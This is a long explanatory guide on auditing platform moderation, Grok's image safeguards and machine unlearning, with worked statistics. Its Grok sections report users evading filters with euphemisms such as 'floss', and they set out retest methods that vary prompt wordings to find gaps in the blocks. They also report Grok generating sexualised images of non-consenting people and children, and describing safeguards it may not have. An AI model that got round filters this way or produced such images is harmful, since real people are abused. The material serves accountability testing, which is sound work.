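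Even a generated picture that shows no real person may derive from pictures of real victims, because people who build image generators often collect training pictures without the consent of those depicted. The researchers acknowledge this problem and judge that the benefits outweigh it. That seems reasonable for 50 posts that hardly anyone saw, but less so if dozens of groups repeated the audit every month. If X's staff deal first with pictures that are spreading, however, an audit with eight views per post will make X look worse than it is.

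Auditors can't create their own test images of child sexual abuse because American law prohibits producing or possessing such material. They have to work with what is already online.

### Why the comparison group matters

In August 2026 the World Jewish Congress published an audit called *Flagged and Failed*. Between February 2025 and April 2026, Jewish community members across Europe used a purpose-built app to record 754 antisemitic posts on six platforms and note whether they had also flagged each post to the platform. In May 2026 the researchers checked which posts were still up. Israel National News (2026) reports that 19.5% of the flagged posts were gone, compared with 18.2% of the posts that users hadn't flagged.

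About one in five flagged posts disappeared, but comparison with the unflagged posts suggests that nearly all of those would have disappeared anyway. Tracking only the flagged posts would have made flagging look responsible for all of these disappearances. The World Jewish Congress concluded that reporting made virtually no measurable difference.

That conclusion is unsound because the two groups of posts were not alike. Users chose what to flag, and they flagged most heavily on Facebook, which had the lowest removal rate. The Jerusalem Post reports that they had flagged 76% of the 259 Facebook posts in the collection and that Facebook's removal rate was only 13.9%. The published percentages imply about 290 flagged posts across all platforms, so roughly two-thirds of them were on Facebook. TikTok removed 64.4% of the posts recorded there, but those posts made up less than a tenth of the collection.

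A lopsided mix like this can hide a real effect. In the invented example below, flagging raises the removal rate by ten percentage points on both platforms, yet the totals show no difference at all:

| | Flagged posts | Removed | Unflagged posts | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow platform | 90 | 18 (20%) | 70 | 7 (10%) |
| Fast platform | 10 | 7 (70%) | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Total | 100 | 25 (25%) | 100 | 25 (25%) |

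The real figures contain a hint of this. TikTok removed 70.6% of the posts that users had flagged and 64.4% overall, so its rate for unflagged posts must have been below 64.4%. But the collection held only about 73 TikTok posts, and users may have flagged the worst of them.

The label "unflagged" is also unreliable, because it means only that the person using the app hadn't flagged the post, and someone else may have. With groups of this size, chance alone could shift the overall difference by about six points in either direction. The figures make it unlikely that flagging had a very large overall effect, but it could easily have had a modest benefit that they don't reveal.

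The finding that 613 of the 754 posts were still up doesn't depend on the comparison and is much firmer. It shows a broken promise only where a platform had said it would remove such posts. Platforms removed about 35% of the posts that incited violence and none of the 28 that compared Israeli policy to Nazism. Most platforms' rules plainly forbid calls to murder, so leaving up the other 65% of the posts that incited violence is hard to excuse. The comparisons with Nazism fall under the definition of antisemitism the audit used, but a platform may never have said it would remove them.

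### Who reports, and by which route

Removal rates also differed by reporting route in Denmark, though less than on X. *Tech-giganternes manglende moderation af antisemitisk indhold* (2026), by AKVAH, a Danish group that monitors antisemitism, describes the group's reports to Meta and TikTok in late 2025. Both companies removed more of the content reported as illegal than of the content reported as breaking their own rules, but they removed less than half overall.

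Who reports the content may also affect whether a platform removes it. Platforms removed 52.53% of the antisemitic posts reported in 2025 by CyberWell, a non-profit with "trusted partner" status at Meta, TikTok and YouTube, according to Israel National News. Instagram left up 93% of the hateful and extremist content that the ADL's researchers reported for a 2026 study, according to The Forward's *Moderation cuts leave most extremist, antisemitic content on Instagram unchecked, ADL finds*. CyberWell's status may explain some of the difference, but the two groups also reported different posts on different sets of platforms.

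The ADL's 2024 audit addressed the question more directly. Its researchers reported posts from ordinary accounts, waited seven days, and then reported through the ADL's privileged channel as a "trusted flagger". Some platforms responded to the ordinary accounts after the seven days were up, and the ADL didn't credit those responses to the ordinary reports. Some of the apparent effect of trusted flagger status may therefore come from late responses to ordinary reports. Randomly assigning each post to one channel would have avoided this problem.

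An auditor who wants to know how platforms treat ordinary users should therefore report from accounts that they can't connect with her.

### Copyright notices beyond the large platforms

Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *A Law of One's Own* that copyright notices work far less well across the web as a whole than on X, where they had a perfect record. They tracked 70,502 web addresses listed in 1,564 copyright notices about intimate images from Lumen, a public archive of takedown requests. Only 4% of the addresses were gone from their host sites within 48 hours, and more than half still worked after 60 days. Google removed the addresses from its search results somewhat faster.

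The most likely explanation for the gap is the kind of website involved. In a larger set of notices, covering more than 85 million web addresses from 2012 to 2024, small websites accounted for most of the complaints. Many websites are also outside the United States, where threats based on American copyright law have little effect. X, by contrast, is a large American company with an established system for copyright claims.

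This study observed real notices and didn't randomly assign which pages received one, so it can't show how many pages would have vanished without a notice. Most of the notices also came from commercial performers protecting their income, not from victims of an abusive former partner. The researchers relied on the status code that a web server returns for each address, but some websites return the code for "success" with a page saying that the video has gone, which would make removal look rarer than it was. Still, no plausible correction would bring the 4% close to the 100% on X.

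### Removing what was reported and missing the rest

A platform can remove every item on an auditor's list and still have the same problem the next day. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) gives an example. The American watchdog group found more than 300 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that showed children in sexual situations. Most used AI to animate an ordinary photograph of a child, and most promoted AI image and video apps. Meta had approved the advertisements and earned money from them.

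Within hours of receiving the findings, Meta removed about 150 ads that were still visible in its Ad Library, a public database of ads it has run. It had already removed more than a hundred others. The Tech Transparency Project kept looking and over the following days found that Meta was still running dozens of ads of the same kind. An auditor who checked only the reported ads would have missed these and recorded a complete success.

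Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Bloomberg that many of the ads were already gone before the group flagged them, that most had appeared fewer than 200 times, and that the advertisers had spent under $5,000 in total. The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026) reports both this reply and the group's estimate that the 332 ads reached more than 29,000 people. The figures are consistent, since 29,000 people across 332 ads averages fewer than 90 per ad. Stone also said that the people behind the ads keep changing tactics to evade detection. All of this bears on how much harm the ads did, but it doesn't explain how Meta came to approve them or why new ones got through after the warning.

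The Tech Transparency Project searched for bad ads, so its work can't show what share of such ads Meta catches. It does establish that the ads existed, and the San Francisco City Attorney's letter to Meta, Chiu (2026), refers to an independent review of many of them.

Changing tactics can't fully explain Meta's wider problem with "nudify" apps, which turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, collected ads for these apps and found that at least 5,909 of them promoted websites or publishers Indicator had already named to Meta. Comparing new ads with a list of known offenders is one of the easiest checks a platform can run. An auditor should therefore record the advertiser and web address with each item, and search for both again after the clean-up.

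### What the platforms' own figures leave out

Large platforms publish transparency reports with very high removal totals. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions, and the European Commission collects the explanations in a public database. One entry, the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), records TikTok's decision in May 2026 to remove a post as misinformation after its own investigation. It gives the time, the type of restriction and the rule that TikTok applied.

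Entries like this are useful for studying what platforms take down and why, but a platform creates one only when it acts. If X had recorded the Michigan audit this way, the database would contain 25 entries for the copyright removals and none for the 25 nudity reports that X ignored. Anyone who relied on the database would think that X had removed everything reported to it.

The figure an auditor wants is the share of violating posts that the platform removes:

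removal rate = removed ÷ (removed + missed)

Transparency reports give the number of posts removed, so a platform that removed a million posts and missed ten thousand would publish the same total as one that removed a million and missed ten million. A rising total could mean better enforcement or more abuse. Meta's EU reports count the complaints from users and trusted flaggers that led to a removal, but an auditor also needs the number of those that did not, and preferably a random sample of them to examine.

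Platforms can also record removals under the wrong category. When Meta responded to the Tech Transparency Project's warning, it relabelled more than a hundred previously removed ads from adult content violations to child exploitation. A count of child-exploitation removals based on the original labels would have missed these ads.

### The Take It Down Act

Outsiders can now check platforms against the Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images and known identical copies. A platform that misses the deadline can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. When the duty took effect on 19 May 2026, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints. It had already written to 15 large companies, including X and Meta, to remind them of the date.

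Enforcement has so far focused on whether platforms accept removal requests at all. In May the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools because they appeared to have no process for requesting removal. Anyone can check for such a process by visiting the website and looking for a form, but finding one doesn't show whether the platform removes what is reported. The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case under the Act since sending the letters, and no controlled test of compliance seems to have been published.

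The Michigan design would need changes for such a test. The Act protects real people, so a request about an invented woman may not be valid, and a platform could lawfully ignore it. A volunteer who agreed to have her picture posted couldn't truthfully claim that she hadn't consented. The more honest approach is to follow real requests, with the help of victims or the charities that advise them. The FTC has suggested that platforms give every request a confirmation number and share status updates, which would help establish when the 48 hours began. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (September 2026), the FTC directs victims to the complaints website once that time has passed.

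The test would have no control group, because it would be wrong to ask half of these victims to leave their pictures unreported. It wouldn't need one, since a control group would show whether the report caused the removal, and the Act requires only that the picture be gone in time. If an auditor followed 59 randomly chosen valid requests and the platform met the deadline in every case, she could be 95% confident that it meets the deadline at least 95% of the time. But victims who contact a charity aren't a random sample, and may well have the hardest cases.

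She should also look for copies. In a trial before their main study, the Michigan researchers posted the same picture twice on X and reported one copy for copyright infringement. X left the other up, even when the same account had posted both. If an identical copy is still up after the Act's 48-hour deadline, she would have good reason to ask the platform how it searched for copies.

The main objection to a short deadline is that it encourages platforms to remove things they shouldn't. The penalty applies only to pictures wrongly left up. If a moderator thinks there is only a 1% chance that a request is valid, leaving the picture up has an expected cost of about $530 at the maximum penalty, while removing it costs the platform almost nothing. Copyright law has long had a similar problem, and Qiwei and colleagues quote one critic's complaint that "we cannot remedy wrongful takedowns quickly".

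The audit of X unintentionally provides some evidence for this worry. The 25 copyright claims that X accepted all came from people who didn't exist. X removed the pictures and suspended the accounts that had posted them. That was a good outcome here because the pictures looked like genuine abuse, but someone who wanted to silence a critic could try the same form.

A platform that deletes whatever anyone reports would score 100% in every audit described so far. An auditor can catch this only if the platform shares a random sample of what it removed, with personal details masked, so that the auditor can count how many of the requests were false.

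## Retesting an AI service after its owner says harmful output has stopped

To check a claim that an AI image service has stopped making harmful pictures, an auditor has to request such pictures again and count how often the service makes them. Audits of social networks track existing posts, but an image service can make a new picture for anyone who asks, so there may be no post to report and no known image to match. The best-documented recent case is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is available on his social network X. In January 2026 X announced measures to stop Grok from undressing people in photographs, and several groups then tested whether the measures had worked.

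### The flood of images and the fix

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes three ways people could reach Grok. They could tag the @Grok account in a thread on X and get a public reply, chat with Grok privately inside X, or use a separate Grok app and website. Pictures from the private chat, the app and the website stayed private unless the user shared a link.

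On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those of other people. Within days, people were using Grok to undress strangers, including children. Some users got past the filters with innocent-sounding words such as "floss". X and xAI say they began investigating on 28 December. In its first official response, on 3 January, X blamed users for their prompts and announced no change to Grok, as Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported.

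On 8 January xAI blocked such requests to the public account and limited that account's image tools to paying subscribers. It told the Commissioner that it extended the block to the private chat, app and website on 14 January. X announced new restrictions the same day. Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) quotes X as saying it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". X also promised to block all users from creating such images in countries where they are illegal.

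Taken literally, X's statement about "the Grok account" covers only the public account, so a bikini picture from the Grok website wouldn't contradict it. The picture would, however, contradict what xAI told the Commissioner. Before starting, an auditor has to decide which of the two claims to test.

### The Reuters retest

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, ran the most informative test. They gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, so the test needed no photographs of strangers. They asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They also invented stories in which the person had not consented and, in some cases, was shy or had survived abuse.

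The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. They ran another 43 prompts on 27 and 28 January, and Grok produced sexualised images for 29.

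The reporters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama, none of which produced images. This rules out the excuse that the prompts were too ambiguous for an AI system to recognise as harmful. It also suggests that blocking such prompts was feasible in January 2026.

The test is strong evidence that Grok still failed after the fix. Even if we use only the second round, the true failure rate for prompts like these was probably between about half and four-fifths. But the reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test didn't measure how often Grok would have produced those.

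It is tempting to read the two rounds as an improvement, from 82% to 67%. To check, write *p₁* and *p₂* for the two rates and *n₁* and *n₂* for the numbers of prompts. The 95% interval for the fall is

(*p₁* − *p₂*) ± 1.96 × √[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n₁* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n₂*]

With 45 of 55 and 29 of 43, this gives a fall of 14 points, plus or minus 17. The true change could be anything from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 3, so the test doesn't establish that Grok got better. In *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, published on 3 February, Reuters reporters said they could not tell whether the lower rate came from a changed model, a changed policy or chance.

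The uncertainty is even greater than the formula gives, because the formula assumes that prompts are independent. In at least one conversation they weren't, since a reporter got a bikini picture of a colleague and then asked for more extreme versions.

A more basic problem with using these figures to judge the fix is that Reuters had no results from before X announced the restrictions. The first round began on the day of the announcement, and the second came about two weeks later. Even a clear fall between them would have shown only that something changed in late January.

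### Counting pictures and counting successful requests

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) covers the period before the fix, but it measures something different. The campaign group's researchers took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. With help from an AI tool, they classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million images in 11 days. They also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

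Sampling error for the 3 million figure is small, at about 30,000 images either way. It is proportionally much larger for the images of children, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualised" matters more than sampling error. It included photorealistic people in swimwear, and the researchers did not see the prompts or the original photographs. They therefore could not say how many of the 3 million images showed somebody who had not consented, or who was already wearing a bikini in the original.

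The Center for Countering Digital Hate measured the volume of output, and Reuters measured how often a harmful request succeeds. The two are related:

harmful images = harmful requests × share of those requests that succeed

Suppose users make 100,000 harmful requests a day and 80% succeed, producing 80,000 images. The company then restricts the tool to subscribers, and requests fall to 20,000 a day. If 80% still succeed, the tool produces 16,000 images. The volume has fallen by four-fifths, but a subscriber's harmful request is as likely to succeed as before.

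This is why Reuters could report that Grok's public account no longer produced the same flood of images, while most of Reuters' own requests still succeeded. The reduction matters a great deal to the people in the pictures, but it isn't evidence that Grok had stopped complying with such requests.

In March 2026, X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Commissioner did not accept this as proof of an effective fix, partly because X had not given the original number of violations. A 50% cut from 3 million, for example, would still leave 1.5 million. xAI supplied no figures on how well the fix worked in its app and website.

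Two results from AI Forensics, a European non-profit, seem to conflict. The group found people in minimal clothing in over half of a set of more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, and by 13 and 14 January that share had dropped to nearly 10%. But when it analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January, it found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Desmarais, in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*.

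Grok probably did not return to its earlier behaviour within five days. Outsiders can see a private Grok conversation only if someone shares the link, so the 2,000 conversations may have come from users with unusual interests. Desmarais does not report how AI Forensics chose them. The finding shows that people were still getting sexual images from Grok, but not what share of its output was sexual or how many images showed real people. The earlier fall to 10% is better evidence of change because it compares two samples of images. Most of that fall came before X's announcement on 14 January, so the restrictions of 8 January are a more likely cause.

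Euronews also tried its own prompt on 20 January, and Grok refused. One refusal is almost worthless as evidence because, by the calculation behind the rule of three, a single clean test is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%. Grok's reply also included a claim that xAI had installed blocks against such images, but a chatbot can produce a confident description of its own safeguards whether or not they work.

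### Old pictures and new posts

In September 2026 the New York Times and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported on child abuse images on X. Some descriptions of their findings don't distinguish between what Grok generated and what users posted.

The Centre found 65 cases in which Grok had generated sexualised or exploitative images of children, some of them made from photographs of known abuse victims. PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak*, a Hungarian summary, dates these cases to before X tightened its restrictions. According to the subheading of *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026), the Centre found that Grok "continues to generate banned content". But the body of the article says only that Grok has enabled users to make such material, which fits the earlier dates. If PCWPlus' dates are correct, the 65 cases show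 how serious the original failure was, but not whether the fix worked.

The New York Times separately found more than 75 known abuse images that users had posted on X between January and June. Some got hundreds of views. The fingerprint matching that X says it does failed to stop these images, and that failure is unrelated to Grok. X replied that it had acted against 780,000 accounts in the previous month and had sent 1.3 million images to the American clearing house for such reports during the year. Like the totals in transparency reports, these figures don't include what X missed.

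Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website. However, someone could have made them before January. An auditor who finds such a picture should look for its creation date before treating it as evidence that the fix failed.

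### How to run a better retest

1. Write the prompts and save them before the fix, with the results. A journalist who has just found a harmful output should run a full batch that day, because nobody can measure the old behaviour once the company has changed the service.
2. Run each prompt several times in a fresh conversation. Image generators involve chance, and the same words may fail once and succeed a minute later.
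3. After the fix, repeat the saved prompts word for word. Then add new wordings and report the two sets separately. The company may have blocked the exact phrases that appeared in the press, and a user who tries "floss" instead of "underwear" will find out quickly if it did.
4. Vary the people in the photographs. A male reporter for The Verge found that Grok would readily undress him, as Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) relates. An auditor who used only pictures of women could have missed this.
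5. Test every way of reaching the service. The Verge's reporter got his pictures from the app, the chat inside X and the website, which didn't even ask him to open an account. xAI also sells developers direct access to Grok, and that needs its own test.
6. Record the date, time, country, type of account and any version number. X's country blocks mean that a refusal in London may say nothing about Texas, and a free account may fail only because the feature now costs money.
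7. Include harmless requests, such as putting the same person in a winter coat. If those fail too, the service may be down or may have stopped editing photographs altogether.
8. Run the same prompts on rival systems in both rounds.
9. Have someone who doesn't know which round a picture came from decide whether it is sexualised.

Repeating identical prompts also helps small tests detect change. With different, independent prompts in each round, an auditor would need about 140 per round for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 82% to 67%. Suppose instead that Reuters had run the same 55 prompts twice and successes had fallen from 45 to 37, again 82% to 67%, because ten prompts had stopped working and two had started to. If nothing about Grok had changed, each switch would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as ten to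 two would be 158/4,096, or about 4%. Reuters' actual second batch was smaller than its first, so it can't have been a complete repeat.

This method works only for requests that the auditor can lawfully make, which generally excludes asking for sexual images of children. Evidence that a service produces such images has to come mostly from ones that other people have already generated.

### A changed model or a new filter

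A retest can show that Grok no longer returns a picture, but not whether xAI retrained the image model or only added a filter to suppress its output. The Verge's reporter did sometimes get a blurred image, which suggests that the model had made the picture and a later step had censored it. In the Reuters test, 24 prompts produced no sexualised image of the subject, but Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. Other attempts ended in silence, a generic error or a picture of somebody else. Either a filter or a fault could cause any of these results.

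xAI's answers to the Privacy Commissioner are better evidence. The company said it filtered both requests and outputs, and that after the scandal it refined the classifiers that do this. The January measures listed in the Commissioner's report don't include retraining the image model, so presumably the model could still make the pictures and stopping them depended on the filters working everywhere.

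Filters can also stop working later. The company may change the underlying model, as xAI did in July 2025 when Grok Imagine replaced an older image model, Aurora. It may add a new way to reach the model, as it did with the "Edit Image" button, or loosen a filter that blocks too many harmless beach photographs. Users may also find new wordings that get past the filter. Nobody seems to have documented such a lapse in Grok's January restrictions, but the Reuters figures stop on 28 January, so they can't rule out a later one.

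X and xAI dispute that they have done too little. xAI answered questions from Reuters with "Legacy Media Lies", and neither company explained what had changed between the two rounds. They told the Canadian regulator that they were taking all reasonable steps and had since improved their detection of requests to remove clothing, but they refused to suspend Grok's image tool. The Commissioner concluded in June that they had not yet shown that the safeguards worked.

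By November, X was describing the protections differently. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement that they are designed to refuse requests for "explicit images of minors or real people". This could be a weaker promise than X's January one, because a bikini picture may not count as explicit. The statement responded to lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon, which allege that Musk's companies deliberately launched Grok with weak safeguards. The companies' side blames "bad actors" for misusing the tool (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). New Mexico filed a similar suit on 1 December (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*).

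X and xAI have promised the Canadian regulator that an independent firm will audit all three ways of reaching Grok every year and report statistics on how well the safeguards work. The auditor could ask for the number of harmful requests and the share that succeeded, which no outsider has been able to measure. But a lapse could go unnoticed for months between audits, and the companies will produce the promised quarterly reports themselves.

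## Checking whether deleted training data still influences a model

Retesting a chatbot or an image service shows what it still produces. But a customer who asks a shop to delete her record may want to know whether it still affects a model, even if she never sees the record in the model's output.

Deleting a training record from storage does not change the model's weights. Each training step updates the weights left by the previous step, so the effect of one record is spread across the weights and mixed with the effects of all the others. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) adds that someone who can only query the model can often still recover information about the deleted record.

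### How close to a reference model is close enough

The goal is still to match the reference model, which was trained without the forget set. Most practical methods only approximate it. Researchers describe the remaining gap with two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), borrowed from differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what a computation reveals about any one person's data.

Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, give the definition. Write *U* for a model that has trained on all the data and then unlearned the forget set, and *A(D_r)*, as before, for a reference model. Both vary by chance from one run to the next. The method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set *R* of possible models,

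Pr[*U* ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A(D_r)* ∈ *R*] + δ

Pr[*A(D_r)* ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*U* ∈ *R*] + δ

A test divides all possible models into those it flags and those it doesn't, so *R* can be the set of models flagged by any test. For every test, the probability of flagging an unlearned model must be at most e^ε times the probability of flagging a reference model, plus a small allowance δ. The same bound must hold with the two kinds of model swapped.

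If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, a test that flags 1% of reference models can flag at most 2.7% of unlearned ones. At ε = 10, this factor rises from 2.7 to about 22,000, so the same test could flag every unlearned model without breaking the guarantee. An auditor should therefore ask for the value of ε whenever a developer calls its unlearning "certified".

### Membership inference step by step

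An auditor can use membership inference to look for a gap between the two kinds of model. The ordinary test checks whether a record was in the training data, which isn't quite right here because an unlearned record was once in that data. *SMI* (2026) makes a similar argument that ordinary membership inference is structurally mismatched to this task. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) adapts the test to distinguish records the model has unlearned from records it never saw.

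The strongest version builds a separate test for each record:

1. Train many models with the claimant's own procedure, with the record included, and then unlearn it. Train many others that never see the record.
2. Ask each model about the record and note the probability *p* that it gives to the correct answer. Convert this to a score, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because these scores tend to follow a bell curve.
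3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from the unlearned models and another to the scores from the models that never saw the record.
4. Get the score of the model under audit and see which curve makes it more likely.
5. Repeat step 4 on fresh models whose history the auditor knows, and count how often the test is right.

Suppose models that never saw a photograph have an average score of 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 73% for the correct answer. Models that trained on the photograph and then unlearned it average 2, or about 88%. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the audited model scores 2, that score is e², or about 7.4, times as likely if the model unlearned the photograph as if it never saw it.

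Many researchers have used a test that takes less compute and applies the same rule to every record. Hayes and colleagues found that this test substantially overstates how well unlearning works. For example, a blurred photograph might get a low score from every model, so a moderately low score may still be suspiciously high for that photograph, and only a test built for it would detect this.

They also found that two leading unlearning methods made more than half of the records that stayed in the training set easier to identify as training data, which reduced privacy for people who had not asked for deletion. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) reports that most approximate methods failed to protect both the deleted and the retained records satisfactorily. An auditor should therefore test some retained records too.

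### Turning the guesses into a bound on epsilon

The counts from step 5 give two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unlearned models that the test correctly flags as having once trained on the record. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of reference models that it wrongly flags. If *R* is the set of models that the test flags, the first inequality in the definition becomes

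TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

and rearranging it gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose δ is zero and the test flags 30% of unlearned models and 1% of reference models. Then ε is at least ln(0.30/0.01) ≈ 3.4, so a developer's claim that ε = 1 would be false.

The auditor only has estimates of the two rates, so she needs to allow for chance. If she tested 1,000 models of each kind and flagged 300 of one and 10 of the other, the 95% confidence limits least favourable to her case are about 27% and 1.8%. These give a lower bound on ε of about 2.7, which still refutes a claim that ε = 1 but no longer refutes a claim that ε = 3.

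The definition covers every possible test, so a high bound from one test is enough to refute a claim. A low bound doesn't prove the claim, because a better test might break the inequality. For example, an auditor who guessed by tossing a coin would flag both kinds of model equally often and get a bound of ln 1 = 0 for every method, including one that did nothing.

Triantafillou and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with a 2023 competition in which more than 1,100 teams attempted to make an age-guessing model forget some of the faces it had learned from. For each face, the organisers tested many decision rules and kept the one that best separated unlearned from retrained models. This makes the test stronger, but a rule they didn't try might separate the models better.

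The choice of test questions can also hide a failure. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) describes language models that matched the reference model on the phrasings used during unlearning but still produced the facts when the questions were paraphrased. Of the models produced by methods that train directly against particular phrasings, 77–87% failed the paraphrase test.

A high bound shows only that unlearned models differ detectably from reference models, not that the customer's details are still in the model. For example, the test can detect when a method makes a model unnaturally bad at recognising her photograph. That would still be a privacy failure, because it would reveal that the photograph was once in the training data.

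### The July 2026 audit of unlearning methods

Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an auditor on these ideas in July 2026. It tests many deleted items at once:

1. Set aside a pool of items and choose half of them at random.
2. Train a model on the chosen half together with the retain set, then use the unlearning method to remove the chosen half.
3. Using only the unlearned model's outputs, guess which items were chosen, skipping the least certain ones if necessary.
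4. Repeat with new random choices, and convert the average number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε, with 95% confidence.

After perfect unlearning, about half the guesses would be right. The researchers ran the audit on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and on Shakespeare's plays. For the plays, the model predicts text one character at a time, and the deleted items are the lines of particular roles. The table gives the bounds for five methods. For the photographs, the last three figures come from tests where the researchers picked the pool at random.

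| Method | What it does | Bound on photographs | Bound on Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model clipping (certified) | Limits the size of the weights and adds random noise, then fine-tunes on the retain set | About 0 | Not tested |
| Rewind-to-delete (certified) | Returns to an earlier state of the model, continues on the retain set and adds noise | Very small | Not tested |
| Plain fine-tuning | Continues training on the retain set only | 81.5 | 16.06 |
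| Gradient ascent | Trains the model to do worse on the forget set, then fine-tunes on the retain set | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Hessian-based unlearning | Estimates how the forget set moved the weights, reverses that movement and adds noise | 142.5 | 4.18 |

The Hessian-based result is the most instructive because that method comes with a formal certificate. The certificate's proof assumes that the training loss is convex, meaning it is shaped roughly like a bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the proof didn't apply to the model the researchers tested. Accuracy alone showed that the unlearning had failed. Afterward, the model classified 67% of the forgotten pictures correctly but only 51% of new ones, although a model that had never seen either set should do about equally well on both.

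The bound of 142.5 describes the whole pool of 4,500 pictures. By the auditor's formula, it corresponds to guessing correctly on about 71% of the 3,000 pictures for which the auditor made a guess, compared with 50% by chance. A 71% success rate on a single picture would give a bound of only about 0.9. The audit is good at combining faint traces from many pictures, which makes it useful for judging a method but less informative about the risk to one customer.

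The difference between certified and uncertified methods is also smaller than it looks in the table. Certified methods leave so little trace of each picture that the researchers had to group the pictures into six batches of 750 and guess which three the model had trained on. There are only 20 ways to choose three batches from six, so even if the auditor had chosen correctly in all 100 tests of model clipping, the bound would have been only about 3.2. In the tests of uncertified methods, the highest possible bound was over 1,000.

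A bound near zero shows that the auditor did little or no better than chance, which counts in favour of model clipping. But the researchers tested model clipping with certificates for ε as high as 100,000, and an audit whose bound can't exceed 3.2 could never refute a certificate that high. Refuting it would also achieve little, because such a certificate guarantees almost nothing. The researchers tried to find out how much the audit underestimates ε by running it on simpler, convex problems, where they expected closer agreement. In one of those tests, the bound was only 2.3 for a method certified at ε = 100.

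Two of the three people who ran this audit, Koloskova and Koyejo, helped invent model clipping, so they were checking their own method. Their code is public, so someone else could repeat the work.

The results depended heavily on which data was deleted. When the forget set came mostly from different categories than the retain set, the bound for the Hessian-based method fell from 142.5 to 10. On Shakespeare, a method that alternates between learning the retain set and unlearning the forget set scored anywhere from 0.17 to 14.42, depending on its settings. A developer who cites a good audit result should therefore say which data and settings produced it, and whether its own product uses the same ones.

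Repeating this audit on a large commercial model would be extremely expensive, because testing one setting of model clipping took about 1,100 rounds of training and unlearning. In practice, an auditor can use the audit to judge a method on small models, but must then argue that the method works equally well on the large one.

### Whether the June and July audits conflict

A month earlier, *Auditing Machine Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten unlearning methods on six datasets. Its approach, based on the idea of a "proof of ignorance", needs neither a reference model nor many comparison models. The paper found that methods based on the Hessian, or on a related quantity called Fisher information, failed to unlearn the requested data even when they had a formal certificate.

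The June result is compatible with the July finding that certified methods passed, because the methods that passed in July were model clipping and rewind-to-delete. The Hessian-based method failed in both studies. The July explanation, that the proof doesn't cover neural networks, probably accounts for the June result as well. Neither study found an error in a proof. An auditor should therefore read the conditions of a certificate and check that the claimant's model meets them.

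The studies disagree about fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues judged methods based on it to be effective, but plain fine-tuning got some of the worst results in the July audit. This may be partly because the term covers several methods. In their survey, Xue and colleagues use it for methods that train the model on the forget set with wrong labels, whereas the July audit tested further training on the retain set alone.

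The two audits also set different standards. A model might be unaffected by the deleted data for most practical purposes and still carry traces of it that add up over thousands of pictures. If a developer claims that its model is statistically indistinguishable from a reference model, the July test is more relevant.

Ye and colleagues also report that unlearning could succeed while the data remained in the original dataset. A good result from their test is therefore evidence about the model, not about what the company still stores.

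### Planting a mark before training

Membership inference is weak when one record barely changes a model. A user who plans ahead can make her data much easier to trace. Sommer, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Athena*, proposed the following procedure for a service that trains on its users' pictures:

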